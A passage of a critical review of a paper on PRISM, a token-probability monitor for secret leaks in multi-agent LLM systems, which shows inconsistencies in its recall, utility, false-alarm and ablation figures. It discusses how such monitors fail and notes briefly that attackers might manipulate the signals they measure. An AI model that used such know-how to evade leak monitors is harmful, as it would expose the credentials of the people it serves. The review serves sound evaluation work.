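| Instruction in the prompt | 49.3% | 21.9 points | 28.0% | 21.0% |
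| detect-secrets | 43.3% | 27.9 points | 27.9% | 2.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 19.2% | 52.0 points | 52.0% | 62.1% |
| Span tagger | 15.0% | 56.2 points | 56.2% | 0.4% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 71.2 points | 71.2% | 10.7% |

The paper reports 100 per cent precision for every defence, meaning no false alarms. PRISM's F1 is 0.832 and its utility, the share of tasks that pass unmodified, is 89.3 per cent.

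PRISM added an average of 5.5 milliseconds per task, or 4.3 according to another passage. If the four agents wrote 1,000 tokens in total, 5.5 milliseconds would be 5.5 microseconds per token, which is very fast for Python code that has to match patterns and compute entropy at each token. Tapwal and colleagues warn that they haven't measured the cost per token in a production system. The judge model took an average of 31 minutes per task, but its results match those of the fixed patterns in every column. It may have failed often and fallen back on the same patterns.

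A leak rate of zero is unusually good. Ogundoyin and Ikram's sanitiser reduced unauthorised disclosures from 96.7 to 29.25 per cent, and 95.5 per cent of the remaining disclosures occurred because the detector missed the data. But their test was harder because private information can be paraphrased. The PRISM benchmark counts a leak only if the final output contains the exact secret.

This definition makes it easier to reach zero. If PRISM masks one token in the middle of a password, the benchmark counts the leak as prevented, even if the user could guess the missing characters. The paper doesn't report how many outputs contained part of a secret.

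The benchmark also doesn't compare PRISM with an obvious alternative, an exact-match filter. An operator with a list of the 40 secrets could hold back the final output, search it for exact matches and remove them. By the benchmark's definition, this would prevent every leak without a false alarm, and it wouldn't need probabilities. To show that PRISM adds value, tests would have to show that it catches secrets the operator hasn't registered, or that it stops secrets before other agents read them.

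### Recall and utility

For eight of the nine defences, reported recall equals the fall in leak rate as a share of all 2,000 tasks. But recall should count only the 1,424 tasks that leaked without a defence, so a defence that prevented all of these leaks would have a recall of 100 per cent. PRISM's reported recall of 71.2 per cent is 1,424 divided by 2,000. The span tagger's reported recall of 56.2 per cent would be 79 per cent if calculated correctly.

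Tapwal and colleagues offer two explanations for how recall can be 71.2 per cent when nothing leaks. One is that recall counts only the leaking tasks that triggered the token monitor, before the final check for registered secrets. The monitor would then have missed about 410 leaking tasks, and the final check would have had to catch them. But they also state that removing this check changes neither the leak rate nor F1.

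The other explanation is that recall counts suspicious passages, some of which PRISM can miss without releasing a complete secret. This could explain why recall is below 100 per cent, but not why it matches the fall in leak rate to three digits for eight defences, so a wrong denominator is more likely. Correcting it would improve PRISM's recall, so the error doesn't by itself cast doubt on the leak rate.

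The utility figure is a more serious problem. If 71.2 per cent of tasks leak without PRISM and none leak with it, PRISM must have changed the outcome of at least 71.2 per cent of tasks, so at most 28.8 per cent could pass unmodified. The reported figure is 89.3 per cent. The span tagger's figures conflict even more clearly. It works on finished text, yet it supposedly prevented leaks in 56.2 per cent of tasks by modifying 0.4 per cent of them.

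One passage in the paper describes utility as the share of clean tasks that pass unmodified. By that measure, PRISM modified 10.7 per cent of clean tasks, which contradicts the claim of no false alarms. Another passage states that all the modified tasks contained confirmed leaks, but 10.7 per cent of the benchmark is 214 tasks, far too few to account for 1,424 prevented leaks.

### Scores on clean tasks

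The risk scores also contradict the claim of no false alarms. Tapwal and colleagues report that 30.8 per cent of the 576 clean tasks, about 177, scored between 0.65 and 0.75. They say that these outputs resemble credentials and that PRISM sanitises them without halting. But even sanitising would alter clean output, and PRISM's published rule is to halt at 0.60, so 31 per cent of clean tasks would trigger a false alarm.

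The number of tasks in each score range reveals further conflicts. The paper reports 457 tasks below 0.30, 184 between the thresholds and 1,359 at or above 0.60. Of the 641 tasks below 0.60, at most 399 can be clean, because the other 177 clean tasks scored higher, so at least 242 must be leaking tasks. At most 184 of these could fall in the masking range, so at least 58 leaking tasks scored below 0.30, where PRISM passes text unchanged.

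However, these counts may be wrong too. According to the paper, 85.1 per cent of leaking tasks scored above 0.65. Adding the 177 clean tasks gives 1,389, but the paper reports only 1,359 tasks above 0.60. It also gives 0.183 as the 25th percentile of all scores, which would put at least 500 tasks below 0.30, not 457.

Tapwal and colleagues support their claim that the scores separate leaking tasks from clean ones with a Mann–Whitney test, which counts the pairs in which the leaking task scores higher. The reported statistic is 408,015 out of 1,424 × 576 = 820,224 pairs, or 49.7 per cent. This is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing. The paper gives a p-value below $10^{-90}$, but this statistic would give about 0.86.

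The statistic may be wrong. About half of the clean tasks scored between 0.10 and 0.25, while most leaking tasks reportedly scored above 0.65, so the scores should rank the tasks better than chance. But many clean tasks scored as high as the leaking ones, so no halting threshold near 0.60 could separate the two groups.

### What the probability signals add

Tapwal and colleagues tested the text and probability signals separately on subsets of 200 tasks. Without the three main text patterns, PRISM missed 4 of 26 leaks, and the paper gives a leak rate of at least 5.3 per cent. Without the probabilities and other internal signals, the leak rate was 1.4 per cent. With all the signals included, it was zero.

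The first test doesn't show how well the probabilities work alone, because PRISM could still use features such as tool use and repetition. The probabilities alone would probably have missed more. The second test is closer to what an operator who can see only the text could achieve.

The complete system's precision, recall and F1 are consistent with 19 leaks caught and 3 false alarms, and the text-only version's with 18 leaks caught, 1 missed and 1 false alarm. The probability signals therefore seem to have caught one more leak but raised two more false alarms. This explains the text-only version's higher F1 (0.947 against 0.927), which Tapwal and colleagues point out. With only 19 leaks, a difference of one could easily be chance.

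They also removed features one at a time by setting their weights to zero. Removing either low entropy or concentration eliminated one false alarm, with no leaks missed. This isn't surprising, since entropy is part of the concentration formula and the two features therefore overlap a lot. Removing the trend feature changed nothing. Removing the identifier pattern, the feature with the largest weight, eliminated two false alarms.

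Tapwal and colleagues didn't refit the other weights or adjust the thresholds after removing each feature, so these tests don't show how well a system designed without that feature would work. Removing a feature that raises the score has much the same effect as using a higher threshold. The results therefore suggest that the halting threshold was slightly too low for this subset. Removing the feature for long runs of digits also eliminated two false alarms, which is impossible as described because that feature's weight was already zero.

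The description of the subset is also inconsistent. The paper states that all 200 tasks contained confirmed leaks, but then there could have been no false alarms. A leak rate of 1.4 per cent isn't possible with 200 tasks either, because two leaks would be 1.0 per cent and three would be 1.5. That rate fits one leak in 74 tasks. Tapwal and colleagues warn that results from the subsets and the full benchmark aren't directly comparable, which can explain differences in F1 between them but not figures that are impossible within a subset.

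Probabilities may be more useful for deciding whether a suspicious string is real. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, asked a code model to complete access keys and checked which results were genuine. For 100 genuine Google keys, token probabilities often started low but exceeded 0.9 by the tenth step. Invented keys had lower, more scattered token probabilities. A monitor could use this difference to avoid halting output over harmless placeholders.

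The same experiment shows why text patterns can be faster. Every Google key starts with the same four characters, so a pattern could flag a key before the probabilities settle. But the model had memorised these keys during training, and the probabilities may rise sooner when it copies a key from its context.

### Halting before a secret appears

PRISM often stopped the agents before any secret had entered the system. Tapwal and colleagues recorded which agent triggered the first halt in 25 cases. It was the planner in 18, the researcher in 5 and the coder in 2. In the same analysis, secrets first entered through the researcher in 14 tasks, the coder in 6 and the planner in none.

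Tapwal and colleagues interpret the early halts as a sign that the planner's probabilities reveal risky intent. But their main explanation for PRISM, that entropy falls during copying, doesn't apply here, because the planner can't copy a secret it hasn't seen. The monitor may instead have reacted to predictable wording in the plan, or to a file name that looks like an identifier. Many harmless plans would have these features too, which might explain why the clean tasks scored high.

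Hidden states may offer better evidence of risk before generation starts. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, trained a monitor to recognise prompts that would lead a model to reveal credentials in its context. With Qwen 7B, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent. They caution that this was a controlled test in which they knew where the credentials were. Unlike PRISM's planner, the model had already read the secret.

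Halting the planner prevents a leak by abandoning the task, so the leak rate means little without a reliable count of how many harmless tasks were completed. If the planner stops early, the last agent may produce an output that contains no secret, and PRISM then passes it unmodified. Such outputs might account for part of the 89.3 per cent utility, though they would be of little use to someone who had asked for working code.

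### Reformatted secrets and informed attackers

Tapwal and colleagues also tested PRISM on secrets whose appearance they had altered in several ways. The average risk score hardly changed, and PRISM detected at least 95.9 per cent of the secrets under every alteration. Each of the other defences missed most of them under at least one alteration.

This result is probably too favourable. The changes appear to have been made to existing outputs, in which case the probabilities would still come from the original secrets. A model that writes a reformatted secret itself may produce different probabilities. The test cases were also unusually easy to detect. Their average score was about 0.75, while 90 per cent of the tasks in the main benchmark scored 0.738 or less.

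The experiments didn't include attackers who know how PRISM works and try to change the signals it measures. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that PRISM would stop such attackers. They also tested PRISM only on simulated companies, so the leak rate on real systems is unknown.
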